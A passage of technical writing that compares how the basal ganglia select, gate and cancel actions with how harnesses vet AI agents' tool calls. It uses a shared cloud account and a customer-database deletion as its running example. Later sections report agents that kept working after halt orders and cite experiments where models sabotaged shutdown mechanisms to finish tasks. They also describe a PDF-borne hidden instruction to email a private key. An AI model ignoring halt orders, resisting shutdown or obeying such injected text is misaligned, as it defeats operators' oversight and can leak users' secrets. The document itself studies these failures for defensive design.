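The total is 0.49 with one bid, 0.66 with two and 0.93 with ten, and it never exceeds 1.03. Without the brake, each bid would add 0.85, so ten would give 8.5. When Gurney and colleagues cut this link in their 1998 simulation, the winning actions no longer got through properly, because the outputs depended too heavily on the number of competitors.

Extra competitors still make it harder to win. In the table, A beats B, but A's action passes at about 51% strength, down from 93% without B. With five equal bids of 0.6, every output would be 0.24 and nothing would pass.

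### Tests in a robot

A model that picks the right channel in a simulation might still fail to control a body. In the 2006 experiments, Prescott and colleagues connected the model to a small wheeled robot with a gripper, in a walled arena 55 centimetres across. The set-up imitated a hungry rat in an unfamiliar box. The robot could look for a wall, follow a wall, look for a cylinder representing food, pick it up, or drop it in a lit corner that served as its nest. Its simulated fear started high and faded, while its simulated hunger rose until it delivered a cylinder. The model now included a loop through the thalamus that strengthened whichever action was currently selected.

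In five trials of five minutes each, the robot first kept to the walls and then went out to collect cylinders. Selection was clean 84.4% of the time, meaning one behaviour passed at 95% strength or more and all the others at less than 5%. In 10.1% of time steps, the robot continued one behaviour even though another had a higher bid.

This persistence was not enough for the robot to pick up a cylinder. The robot has to back away to make room for its arm, and then it can no longer detect the cylinder, so the reason for picking it up seems to have gone. Prescott and colleagues solved this with a "busy signal", which lets a behaviour raise its own bid until it has finished.

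They then added 0.4 to every bid. This leaves the order of the bids unchanged, so a rule that always picks the highest one would make the same choice as before. But the robot now approached a cylinder, backed up, and drove forward again without grasping it, about 14 times per trial. In five two-minute trials, it never delivered a cylinder. When two behaviours had very high bids, both were partly released. This weakened the feedback to the winner and cancelled its busy signal, and the robot went back to searching.

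The 2024 experiments varied the simulated level of dopamine, a chemical that adjusts how strongly the striatum responds to its inputs. At middle levels, 89% to 95% of selections were clean. At low levels, the robot moved slowly or could not start moving, somewhat like people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost dopamine-producing cells. At high levels, losing behaviours still influenced the robot's movements while it carried out the winning one.

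The robot experiments show that wiring like this can select actions, but not that brains select actions this way. Prescott and colleagues chose the weights for the bids by hand and tuned them until the robot behaved sensibly. Some recordings from rats fit the model. The model raises the output of losing channels, and most channels lose at any given moment, so most output cells should fire more during movement. In a study that Prescott and colleagues cite, 79% of the output cells whose activity was related to movement fired more and 21% fired less. But Prescott and colleagues compared the model with these recordings after the recordings had been published, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

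### What has held up since 2001

Humphries and Gurney (2021), in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, look back at the model after twenty years. Gurney helped build it and Humphries was Gurney's doctoral student, so they are not neutral. They consider one of its most durable parts to be its account of dopamine, in which dopamine strengthens the striatal cells that release actions and weakens those on the indirect pathway.

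Another group used a version of the model to choose actions in Spaun, a simulated brain with 2.5 million neurons. The neuroscientist Rafal Bogacz noticed that the same wiring could carry out a known statistical procedure for choosing among several options as evidence accumulates. This connected research on action selection with research on decisions.

The anatomy has needed more revision. The model treats the external globus pallidus as one population of cells, but the real structure contains at least two, with different inputs and targets. The model also leaves out the internal wiring of the striatum, where the number of known local cell types has at least doubled from three. Humphries and Gurney reply that they knew from the start that the model was flawed and that the right test is whether it was useful. That is a fair standard for a research tool, but the model's usefulness to other modellers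 is not evidence that the basal ganglia are a switch, and some experiments count against that idea.

### Selecting an action is different from permitting it

Gurney and colleagues (1998) wrote that the basal ganglia seem to hold a "veto" over the systems that compete to control movement. But this veto ends for whichever action wins, so the model cannot represent an action that is strongly supported and also forbidden. It sometimes releases no action, but only because the proposals are too weak or too evenly matched. A vetting system has to decide whether an action is permissible, regardless of the alternatives.

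Suppose four subagents share one cloud account whose disk is almost full. Each subagent proposes an action and submits a bid based on the action's urgency.

| Proposed action | Bid | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder with the only copy of the customer database | 0.9 | No |
| Back up the database to another server | 0.6 | Yes |
| Restart the database to install an update | 0.5 | Yes |
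| Compress old logs | 0.4 | Yes |

A selector would choose the deletion. Its bid is rightly high, because deleting the folder would free more space than any other action on the list. Drastic actions are often effective, so the strongest bid may well be the one to refuse. An action gate would block the deletion regardless of its bid. But a gate that checks each action separately could allow both the backup and the restart, and restarting in the middle of the backup would ruin it. The harness therefore needs both a gate and a selector.

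The gate should vet the proposals before the selector chooses one. Otherwise, the selector can choose the deletion every round, only for the gate to block it, while the useful work waits. Vetting first leaves the selector three acceptable actions to choose from. The harness should also check the chosen action again just before running it, because circumstances may have changed. For example, the backup may have started, so restarting the database would no longer be harmless.

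Lowering a dangerous action's bid makes its selection less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the robot, fear lowers the bid for seeking a cylinder, which includes the terms 0.45 × hunger − 0.06 × fear, where both variables run from 0 to 1. Maximum fear therefore lowers the bid by 0.06, and a hunger of 0.14 is enough to offset that. Fear also raises the bids for staying near walls, so it has more influence than this suggests, but it is still only one consideration among several. Designers could make the penalty for danger much larger, but a high enough bid would still outweigh any finite penalty, and an infinite penalty would amount to a prohibition.

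### Which lessons from selection carry over

Making every action pass through a single point is valuable, but evidence from the brain adds little to the case for it. Redgrave and colleagues favour a central switch because it saves wiring and keeps selection separate from other functions. In software, extra links take almost no resources, but extra rules take work. If each of ten subagents needed a rule for dealing with each of the others, someone would have to write and test 90 rules. Security engineers already have the reference monitor, which is a stricter single point than the basal ganglia because the brain also selects actions elsewhere. As a lesson for vetting, the single point is *metaphor only*.

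The common currency is also *metaphor only* for vetting, because a single score lets urgency compensate for danger. It suits subagents less well than an animal's competing systems, which share one body and do badly if the animal does. A subagent that has read a hidden instruction on a web page may give an attacker's command the highest possible urgency, and a busy signal would let it keep raising its bid. A shared scale can still help rank permitted actions if the harness sets the values, but programmers have long assigned priorities to tasks without help from neuroscience. The robot experiments do suggest testing such a system by raising every bid by the same amount and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

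Fixed priority suits vetting better than it suits animals. Redgrave and colleagues argue that vertebrates rank their actions flexibly, but a prohibition should outrank every reason to act, however urgent. In Brooks's robots, avoiding contact with objects is the lowest layer, so the layers above can suppress it. An agent's prohibitions need to be in the top layer, where nothing the model proposes can override them. This is good engineering, but it doesn't come from how brains select actions, so the verdict is again *metaphor only*.

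Persistence *carries over with a change*, though it helps with scheduling actions rather than vetting them. Operating systems often use a lock to keep other jobs out until the current one is done. Locks can cause priority inversion, in which an urgent job waits because a minor one holds the lock. This caused serious computer trouble on the Mars Pathfinder mission in 1997. Prescott and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that schedulers could use the softer method from their model, which gives the current job extra support but still lets a much stronger competitor interrupt it. In the shared account, the restart would then wait for the backup, but a warning that the disk was failing could interrupt it. The harness should change this method to allow interruptions only at points where the job can stop safely, because a half-finished change to a database can do more damage than a delay.

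## Gating: actions held back until they are released

The deletion in the shared cloud account had the highest bid, so only a gate could keep it from running. In the brain, the basal ganglia seem to act as a gate, though neuroscientists disagree about how far they do. Their output nuclei constantly inhibit movement circuits, and a movement that the cortex has prepared doesn't normally start until that inhibition lifts. The brain's gate learns from reward, which may be a poor way to train a check on an AI agent.

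### Following the signs through the circuit

Nearly all the main cell types in the basal ganglia inhibit the cells they connect to. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience works out each pathway's effect by counting its inhibitory links. Inhibiting an inhibitor frees its target, so a pathway with an even number of inhibitory links releases movement and one with an odd number holds it back.

| Pathway | Links in order | Inhibitory links | Effect on movement |
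|---|---|---|---|
| None active (rest) | Output nuclei inhibit the thalamus | 1 | Held back |
| Direct | Striatum inhibits the output nuclei, which inhibit the thalamus | 2 | Released |
| Indirect, short branch | Striatum inhibits the external globus pallidus, which inhibits the output nuclei, which inhibit the thalamus | 3 | Held back |
| Indirect, long branch | Striatum inhibits the external globus pallidus, which inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output nuclei, which inhibit the thalamus | 3 | Held back |

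Cells in the external globus pallidus fire steadily, which partly inhibits the output nuclei. When the indirect pathway quiets these cells, the output nuclei fire faster and restore the inhibition that the direct pathway had lifted.

Releasing a movement doesn't produce it. In a simple version of the circuit, a target's activity is its own drive d minus the inhibition i, and never falls below zero:

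activity = max(0, d − i)

With a drive of 0.6 and an inhibition of 1, the activity is 0. If the inhibition falls to 0.1, the activity rises to 0.5. But if the drive is 0, the activity stays at 0 however far the inhibition falls, because there is nothing to release.

*Cognitive Control*, a post on the Brains Blog, describes where the drive to move comes from. Before a movement, cells in the premotor cortex, a planning area, fire in a pattern that represents the plan but is too weak to start the movement, so an animal can consider an action without doing it. The striatum receives the plan together with information about the situation. If it lifts the inhibition on the thalamus, signals between the thalamus and the cortex strengthen the plan until the movement begins.

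### How dopamine trains the gate

The striatum learns to release the plans that have led to good outcomes in similar situations. *Cognitive Control* uses this learning to answer the homunculus problem: if a theory explains choices by putting a little decision-maker inside the head, it must then explain how that decision-maker decides.

The teaching signal is dopamine. Dopamine cells fire in a burst when an outcome is better than expected and fall briefly silent when it is worse. Standard models treat this signal as a reward prediction error, δ, the difference between the reward received (r) and the reward expected (V):

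δ = r − V

Direct-pathway cells respond to dopamine through D1 receptors, and indirect-pathway cells through D2 receptors. After a burst of dopamine, recently active connections become stronger on direct-pathway cells and weaker on indirect-pathway cells. A dip in dopamine has the opposite effects.

Suppose a rat presses a lever expecting a reward of 0.5 and gets 1, so δ is +0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the connection that favours pressing gains 0.05, the one that opposes it loses 0.05, and the expected reward rises to 0.55. If the next press brings nothing, δ is −0.55 and both connections move back by 0.055. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience notes that the striatum is well suited to this kind of learning because it receives the brain's strongest dopamine input and clears dopamine fastest. Its cells can therefore learn from very brief signals.

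### Plans that the gate can reject

Propose-and-accept models use the same circuit to explain slower human decisions, which take a second or more. The cortex settles on one candidate plan. Other cortical areas may then predict its outcome, which slows the decision but usually improves it. The basal ganglia accept or reject the plan according to how similar plans have turned out before, and can reject it even when there is no competing plan. After a rejection, the cortex proposes another.

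This is the closest thing in neuroscience to an action gate. An agent's language model also proposes one action at a time, and if the gate blocks it, the model looks for another. But the basal ganglia evaluate a plan by its expected reward, so they would release a forbidden action if its expected reward were high enough.

The same dopamine signal also trains the cortex. In simulations, the cortex gets better at proposing plans with practice, so the basal ganglia have fewer plans to consider. If a gate blocks fewer of an AI agent's actions over time, the agent may be proposing safer actions, or it may have become better at proposing actions that get past the gate.

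The neuroscientist Atsushi Nambu gives the basal ganglia a smaller role. In his account, which *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* reviews, the cortex chooses the movement. It first holds back all movements through the hyperdirect pathway, then releases the chosen one through the direct pathway, which controls only when the movement starts. People with Parkinson's disease, whose direct pathway is less active than normal, have trouble starting movements, which fits this account. But their indirect pathway is also overactive, so this doesn't show which pathway is responsible.

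### Switching each pathway on with light

Kravitz, Freeze and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation of parkinsonian motor behaviors by optogenetic control of basal ganglia circuitry*, tested the opposing effects of the two pathways in mice. In a technique called optogenetics, they used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the striatal cells of one pathway only, then switched those cells on with light through an optical fibre.

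They first checked, in anaesthetised mice, whether each pathway raised or lowered firing in an output nucleus. When they switched on the direct pathway, 8 of 10 cells responded, and their firing fell to about 9% of its normal rate. When they switched on the indirect pathway, 4 of 11 cells responded, and their firing rose to 162% of normal.

In awake mice, the light came on ten times for about 30 seconds each. When it activated the direct pathway, nine mice froze less, started walking more often and walked for longer, though no faster. When it activated the indirect pathway, eight mice froze more, started walking less often and walked more slowly. The light had no effect on ten control mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein. Activating either pathway did not change the mice's gait, including the length and timing of their strides. This fits the idea of release, since the walking pattern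 seems to be produced outside the basal ganglia, which influence when it runs.

In another group of mice, Kravitz and colleagues then destroyed nearly all the dopamine fibres in the same part of the striatum. These mice moved slowly and froze often, as people with Parkinson's disease do. Switching on the direct pathway restored their movement to its earlier level.

The experiment shows what the pathways can do, but not how the brain normally uses them, because light makes many cells fire together unnaturally. When Kravitz and colleagues gave drugs that act on D1 or D2 dopamine receptors, the firing of striatal cells also did not change consistently, although the theory suggests it would.

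*Control of basal ganglia output by direct and indirect pathway projection neurons*, published in 2013, used the same technique and found mixed responses in the output cells, but still concluded that these cells form an "inhibitory gate over motor output". *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* cites the same study as evidence for graded control, so the disagreement is partly about how to interpret the same recordings.

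### Both pathways active at once

*Concurrent activation of striatal direct and indirect pathways during action initiation* (Cui, Jun and colleagues, 2013) found that both pathways became active when animals began an action, and that neither did when the animals were inactive. This is evidence against the idea that the indirect pathway simply stops movement, because it would then be quiet when an animal starts to move. Joint activity on one side of the brain came before movements towards the opposite side, and predicted specific movements within half a second.

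At least two theories can reconcile this with opposing pathways. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways mediate action* contrasts the classic view with a theory in which the direct pathway releases the chosen action while the indirect pathway suppresses its rivals. *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections* argues instead that both pathways can respond to the same action. On this account, single fibres from the cortex contact cells of both pathways, and the indirect pathway registers what counts against the action. Both pathways should then be active together, and the action goes ahead if the case for it is stronger. Cui and colleagues measured the combined light from groups of cells, which can't show whether the indirect pathway was opposing the chosen action or its rivals.

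Other results are harder to reconcile with a simple brake. *Complementary Contributions of Striatal Projection Pathways to Action Initiation and Execution* reports that, in animals trained to perform sequences of actions, overactivating the indirect pathway cut the sequences short, as a brake would, but so did inhibiting it. According to *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions*, earlier studies also found that the direct and indirect pathways are active together at the start of a sequence but largely at different times while it continues.

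### Silencing the output

*Motor sequences and the basal ganglia* (2010) tested what happens when the gate is missing. Two monkeys used a joystick to make four quick out-and-back movements to targets on a screen. In some trials the order was random, and in others it was a sequence the monkeys had practised for more than six months. The researchers then injected the internal globus pallidus, the main output nucleus for these movements, with a drug that silences cells.

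Silencing these cells made the monkeys move more slowly and their reaches fall short, by about the same amount in both kinds of trial. If the cells only held movements back, silencing them should have made movement easier or let unwanted movements out. The monkeys still performed the practised sequence fluently. Before the injections, 78% of the later movements in that sequence began too early to be reactions to the target. Afterwards 70% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

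*The globus pallidus pars interna in goal-oriented and routine behaviors* describes a similar experiment in which two monkeys chose between targets that gave different rewards. Silencing the internal globus pallidus on both sides kept them from learning the value of new targets. They still chose correctly between familiar ones, but more slowly.

Well-practised actions therefore don't seem to depend on this output. The drug may have reached only part of the nucleus, and other outputs were still working, so the results don't rule out a gate. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience also points out that a missing signal is different from a signal that opposes movement. In Parkinson's disease, the balance between the pathways shifts against movement, which makes it hard to start moving. Removing the output takes away its influence both for and against movement, and the rest of the motor system keeps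 working without it.

### A gate or a volume control

Many researchers now think that the basal ganglia turn many movements up or down at once, more like sliders on a sound mixer than a gate. Even a simple reach requires many muscles to pull by different amounts at the same time. A rat's output nuclei contain roughly 30,000 cells on each side of the brain, enough to control several hundred muscles separately. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* cites recordings in which the activity of single output cells varied smoothly with the position of particular muscles.

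*Opponent and bidirectional control of movement velocity in the basal ganglia* supports this view with an experiment on speed. The researchers stimulated one of the two pathways while animals were moving. Stimulating either pathway could make later movements faster or slower, and the change outlasted the stimulation. The animals' choice of action stayed the same. Drugs that block dopamine eliminated the effect. Dopamine can therefore train the speed of a movement as well as the decision to make it.

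Both views may be right about different parts of the striatum. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience describes recordings from rats in a T-shaped maze. Each trial began with a click, and a later sound signalled whether to turn left or right for food. Cells in the lower, inner part of the striatum fired at the click and around the reward, but not at the turn signal. This would make sense if these cells released a whole plan at the start and closed it at the end. The upper, outer part of the striatum, which is more closely connected to movement areas, seems to provide the graded control.

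A circuit can also weigh evidence by degrees and still produce a yes or a no. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes a model of the basal ganglia that was trained with dopamine signals and given different mixtures of benefits and costs. Whether the model released an action depended mainly on the ratio of benefits to costs, and the model took longest when the two were nearly equal.

In a 2025 model, the indirect pathway mainly delays decisions. In *How the dynamic interplay of cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic pathways shapes the time course*, Yu, Verstynen and Rubin simulated 300 versions of the circuit, each making 50 choices between left and right. An action won when its cells in the thalamus reached 30 spikes a second. If the direct pathway became dominant early, the circuit committed quickly and rarely changed course. If the indirect pathway became active first, the circuit went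 back and forth between the options for longer. This also activated cells in the external globus pallidus that inhibit the striatum, which prolonged the delay.

All 15,000 simulated trials ended with an action, so the model only ever delayed acting and never prevented it. Yu and colleagues simulated a task that did not allow refusing, so their results can't show whether a real brain could reject both actions. But an action gate needs to be able to refuse permanently, because if it only delayed the deletion of the customer database, the database would still be lost.

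### Default denial in computing

Computer security has its own version of "blocked unless released". In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to detect, because if someone forgets to write a rule granting access, a legitimate user is refused and complains. When a system instead allows access unless a rule forbids it, a missing rule lets people in and nobody may notice.

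A second principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access. The system needs both this and refusal by default, because unwanted actions can get through if they bypass the check or if the check allows whatever it doesn't recognise.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* builds on this work with a rule-based gate for agents, called the Command Gate. To use a sensitive tool, the agent has to choose an action type from a finite list, such as retrieving a document or sending an email, and fill in the details. It can't write free-form commands. A function then allows or denies the action based on its type, its details and the context, which includes who the user is and labels that record where each piece of information came from.

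An attacker might hide an instruction in a PDF telling the agent to email out a private security key. The instruction may fool the model into proposing the email. But the key is labeled "confidential", and the rules forbid emailing confidential material until a separate, recorded step removes the label. The gate therefore blocks the email, even though neither the model nor the gate has detected an attack.

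The paper's theorem states that the gate blocks any action that is missing from A or that σ denies, whatever the model writes, provided that σ is correctly implemented, contains no language model and checks every action.

The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, so it is mainly useful for showing engineers what they have to get right. It doesn't guarantee that the rules are wise. If they allow the agent to delete folders inside a project, the gate will let it delete a folder holding the only copy of the customer database, unless the context records that no backup exists. If a label is wrong, σ can also apply the rules correctly to false information.

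The finite list is also a serious restriction for coding agents, which rely on shell commands. Adding a single action type called "run any command" wouldn't solve this, because the system would still have to check each command, and no program can work out in advance what every possible command will do. For this reason, the paper excludes free-form execution. It sets targets of fewer than 5% of harmless actions blocked, less than a 10% drop in completed tasks and a typical delay under 50 milliseconds, but doesn't report testing a working system against them.

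### Language models lean towards acting

The brain holds actions back by default, but a language model's internal default can be to act. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested six small open models on requests that came with a set of tools. Some requests required a tool call, while others required a different response, such as asking for missing information. The models were right 92% to 99% of the time when they should have called a tool, but only 2% to 42% of the time when they shouldn't have. For example, one model called the music tool after an incomplete request to play music, when it should have asked which song and which device the user meant.

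To find the cause, Shi and colleagues broke down each model's internal activity into simpler features and identified those linked to calling and to not calling. They then measured the margin m, the average activity of the first group minus that of the second. If the models had no leaning, they would call a tool half the time when m was 0. For Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted relationship was roughly:

P(call) = 1 / (1 + e^−(4.0m + 2.13))

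At m = 0, this gives an 89% chance of a call. The chance falls to 50% only at m = −0.53, where the features against calling are clearly stronger. All six models were biased toward calling.

The zero point depends on how one selects and averages the features, so changing the models' activity gives better evidence. When Shi and colleagues shifted that activity to cancel the estimated leaning, five of the six models became more accurate on requests that needed no call, by 4 to 17 percentage points. Most lost no more than 5 points of accuracy on necessary calls, but the smallest model lost almost 9. Telling the models to ask when details were missing had larger effects, both good and bad. In Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose from 38% to 79% on requests that needed no call, but fell from 96% to 68% on those that needed one.

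*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this leaning to the text that a harness puts before the user's request. This text usually describes the model's role, lists the tools and gives a template for tool calls. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average probability of beginning its response with a tool call on 200 coding tasks, given different amounts of this text.

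| Text before the request | Neutral request | Request for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool list and format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role and tool list | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
| Role and format template | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

The template creates the tendency to call a tool, and the tool list makes that tendency depend more on what the user wants. The tendency appears only when there is a task to do. Empty messages and unrelated questions didn't lead to calls.

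Gong and colleagues then compared pairs of requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". They found that "discuss" activates features that suppress the model's tendency to call a tool, while "write" has little effect on it. When they switched off five of these features, the model called a tool on 25.5% of the analysis requests, up from none. They also found a single direction in the model's internal activity that controlled whether it called a tool. Pushing the activity along this direction produced a call on every test request for analysis, and pushing it the other way prevented a call on every request to write code. The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations with many tools, where pushing one way produced calls in 70% of the turns in which the model would have replied in text, and pushing the other way prevented 37% of the calls it would have made.

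The basal ganglia hold a movement back until a releasing signal removes the inhibition. These models instead make the call unless a suppressing signal appears, so their own restraint is a weak substitute for a gate in the harness.

Unnecessary tool calls are usually harmless, and neither team tested whether models lean towards dangerous ones. Most of the models were small. Gong and colleagues also chose verb pairs that reliably changed the model's decision, so the mechanism may be less clear-cut in ordinary use. But larger models also have trouble holding back actions, as GPT-6-astra did when a failed prerequisite should have made it stop.

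### Blocked unless released

Brains and harnesses both need to keep a prepared action from running too early. There is good evidence that the basal ganglia constantly inhibit movement and that the direct pathway lifts this inhibition. The evidence that every action has to pass this gate is weaker, since monkeys could still perform practised movements when much of the basal ganglia's output was silenced. Blocking actions by default works better in software than in brains, because an action in software can wait as long as necessary.

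But engineers already had both of the principles involved. Saltzer and Schroeder published them in 1975, and the earliest paper that Computational Cognitive Neuroscience cites for action selection in the basal ganglia dates from 1989. The verdict on "blocked unless released" is *metaphor only*, although the principle is one of the best available for vetting agents.

Copying the brain closely would make the gate less safe. The brain's gate stays shut if the striatum sends no releasing signal, but if the output nuclei fail, the inhibition that holds actions back disappears. A harness can avoid this failure by giving the passwords and permissions needed for an action only to the code behind the gate, so that the agent cannot act if the gate crashes.

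### Letting the gate learn from reward

In an animal, it makes sense for the same reward to train the part that proposes actions and the part that releases them, because both benefit when the animal eats. But an AI agent's gate has to block actions that complete the task and also do harm, and rewarding the gate for task completion trains it to let them through.

Suppose a gate can't tell which folders have backups. It receives a reward of 1 for allowing a harmless deletion and a penalty of 20 for allowing one that destroys data, which happens once in 50 deletions. Its average reward for allowing deletions is:

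(49 × 1 − 20) / 50 = 0.58

The average is positive, so the gate learns to allow every deletion. With a penalty of 100, the average falls to −1.02 and the gate learns to block them all. But if users report only a third of the losses, and the rest count as successes, the average rises to 0.33 and the gate allows every deletion again. A gate that blocks everything also gets no evidence about which of the blocked actions would have been harmless.

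User approval would be an equally poor reward. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code users were approving 93% of permission requests, so a gate trained to predict their answers could have been right 93% of the time by allowing everything. The guard model in *ToolSafe* had a more suitable reward, based on whether its safety judgments were correct rather than whether the agent finished the task. Mou and colleagues did not need to know about dopamine to choose that reward. The verdict on letting the gate learn from reward, as the brain's gate does, is *metaphor only*, because the brain's gate learns to get the animal what it wants, while an agent's gate must sometimes keep the agent from reaching its goal.

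## Cancellation: stopping an action already under way

An action gate can only hold back an action that hasn't started. Once the woman's arm is moving towards the hot tea, or the deletion of the customer database is running, the only options are to stop it partway or repair the damage afterwards. Psychologists study stopping partway with the stop-signal task, and they interpret the results as a race between going and stopping. People who run AI agents face similar races, which they can lose because a stop order takes effect too late or never takes effect.

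### A race between going and stopping

In a typical stop-signal task, arrows appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant presses a left or right button as quickly as possible. On about a quarter of trials, a tone follows the arrow, and the participant has to try not to press. The time between the arrow and the tone is the stop-signal delay. People usually manage to stop when the delay is short and usually fail when it is long.

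Gordon Logan and William Cowan explained this pattern in 1984 with the race model. The arrow starts a go process, the tone starts an independent stop process, and the participant presses the button only if the go process finishes first.

An experimenter can time the go process because it ends with a button press, but a successful stop leaves nothing to time. The race model makes it possible to work out the missing time. Let D be the stop-signal delay, S the time the stop process takes, and G the time the go process takes on a particular trial. The stop process finishes D + S after the arrow appears, so the participant presses the button if:

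G < D + S

Suppose the delay is 200 milliseconds and the participant fails to stop on 12% of the trials with a tone. According to the model, these are the trials with the fastest 12% of go times. If the fastest 12% of responses on ordinary trials take less than 369 milliseconds, the stop process must finish 369 milliseconds after the arrow:

S = 369 − 200 = 169 milliseconds

This is the stop-signal reaction time. The calculation has to assume that a tone doesn't change the speed of the go process, because only trials without a tone show the full range of go times.

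Most experiments lengthen the delay by 50 milliseconds after each successful stop and shorten it by 50 milliseconds after each failure, so the participant fails to stop about half the time. The two processes are then evenly matched, and S is roughly the typical go time minus the average delay.

### When the stop process never starts

The simple version of the model assumes that every tone starts the stop process. Sebastian, Forstmann and Matzke (2025), in *Reliability of triggering the stop process*, used a version that allows for trigger failures. These can happen because a person doesn't notice the tone, or notices it but doesn't turn it into an internal command to stop.

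The analysis used data from 113 healthy adults who had done the task in a brain scanner. The average go time was 487 milliseconds and the average stop time was 169 milliseconds. The stop process failed to start on an estimated 10.5% of stop trials, though the rate ranged from 2.5% to 45.1% across individuals.

If f is the rate of trigger failures, the chance of failing to stop is:

P(failure) = f + (1 − f) × P(G < D + S)

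Suppose one person's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 487 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, and the stop process always takes 169 milliseconds. If the stop signal comes 200 milliseconds after the go signal, the stop process finishes at 369 milliseconds, which is 1.18 standard deviations below the mean go time. About 12% of go times are shorter than that. If the stop process also fails to start on 10.5% of stop trials, the overall rate of failed stops is 0.105 + 0.895 × 0.119, or about 21%.

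| Stop-signal delay | Stop process finishes at | Failures if it always starts | Failures with 10.5% trigger failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 269 ms | 1% | 12% |
| 200 ms | 369 ms | 12% | 21% |
| 300 ms | 469 ms | 43% | 49% |
| 400 ms | 569 ms | 79% | 82% |

Nearly all the failures at short delays are trigger failures, while most at long delays happen because the stop process is too late. Halving the stop time would reduce failures at the 200-millisecond delay from 21% to about 12%, but faster stopping alone could not bring the rate below 10.5%. For the participant with the most trigger failures, the minimum would be 45%.

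Ignoring trigger failures also makes people look slower at stopping than they are. A researcher who saw this person fail to stop 21% of the time would take the fastest 21% of go times, those below 407 milliseconds, and conclude that the stop process takes 207 milliseconds instead of 169. Researchers have long treated a slow stop-signal reaction time as a sign of poor impulse control in conditions such as ADHD and schizophrenia. But Sebastian and colleagues cite studies that found more trigger failures in both conditions, which suggests that these patients may have trouble starting the stop process, perhaps because their attention lapses.

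The individual estimates are rough because each participant had only 32 stop trials, so a rate of 10.5% means about three trials per person. The statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which usually makes it more accurate. The brain scans give some independent support for taking trigger failures seriously. The trigger failure rate was related to activity in the region of the subthalamic nucleus, while there was little evidence that stopping speed was related to activity during stopping.

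### Doubts about the race model

The race model predicts that failed stops should be faster on average than ordinary responses, because they are the trials on which the go process was quick enough to win. In the data that Sebastian and colleagues used, failed stops took 429 milliseconds on average, compared with 487 for ordinary responses. But the researchers had already excluded two people whose responses violated the model's assumption of independence.

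Weber and colleagues report that such violations occur in many versions of the task, especially at short delays. The tone may slow the go process as well as start the stop process. If so, go times from ordinary trials don't apply to trials with a tone, and the stop time estimated from them will be wrong.

Participants who expect a tone may also wait for it before responding, which makes stopping easier. If they wait too long, or wait longer as the session goes on, the calculation is no longer valid. Experimenters reduce this problem by asking participants to choose between two responses. The choice slows the go process, so participants have less need to wait deliberately.

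One of the two main ways to improve the estimates is to use Bayesian models, which estimate trigger failures together with the whole distribution of stop times, including the long tail of slow ones. No such models exist yet for many of the more complicated stopping tasks, such as stopping one hand while continuing to move the other.

The other approach is to record the muscles directly. On some successful stop trials, the finger muscles start to contract and then relax before the button goes down. The researcher can measure how long after the tone the contraction begins to weaken, which gives a stopping time for a single trial without relying on a race model. This stopping time also excludes mechanical delays, such as the time needed to push down a stiff button. But the method can't measure stopping time on trials where the brain stopped the movement before the muscles began to contract.

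Weber and colleagues cite a study in which stop-signal reaction times and muscle recordings both had low test-retest reliability, meaning that a person's score on one day was a poor guide to their score on another. Within one session, the two halves of the data agreed well. These measures are therefore better for comparing conditions in a single experiment than for deciding who is good at stopping.

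### Telling an agent to halt

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* ran something like a stop-signal task for AI agents. Each agent had to check a server's health by looking at its disk space, memory, workload and busiest programs, then write a summary. After the agent's first or second command, an order to halt appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. The experimenters recorded whether the agent issued any more commands and whether it mentioned the order.

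The 40 agents in the earlier result, none of which stopped, used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better on the same task.

| Agent and where the order appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the order but continued | Never mentioned the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI models, command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
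| Two OpenAI models, message | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, command output | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The OpenAI models that noticed the order typically finished the job, wrote the summary and then added that someone had asked them to stop. The race model has no good equivalent for this, because a participant who hears the tone is trying to stop and may be too slow, whereas these agents had plenty of time to stop and continued.

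An agent has good reason to ignore orders in command output, because attackers also hide instructions there. If it obeyed every halt order it read there, any hostile server could stop its work. This reason doesn't apply to the agents that ignored the order when it came as a message.

The timing of the order also matters. The researchers who ran the halt experiments also tested a notice at login telling AI agents to stay out, and GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials. When told to halt mid-task, it did not stop in any of 20 trials. This resembles the difference between restraint and cancellation in people, although the cause is probably different. Unlike an agent at the login screen, an agent in the middle of a task has a list of steps still to do.

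Some models go beyond ignoring an order and try to prevent a shutdown. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* cites 2025 experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues warned models that their environment was about to shut down. Several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of trials, even when their instructions told them to allow the shutdown.

### Changed instructions and failed prerequisites

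Users often want to redirect an agent rather than stop it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. When the agent was about 60% of the way through a task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a detail.

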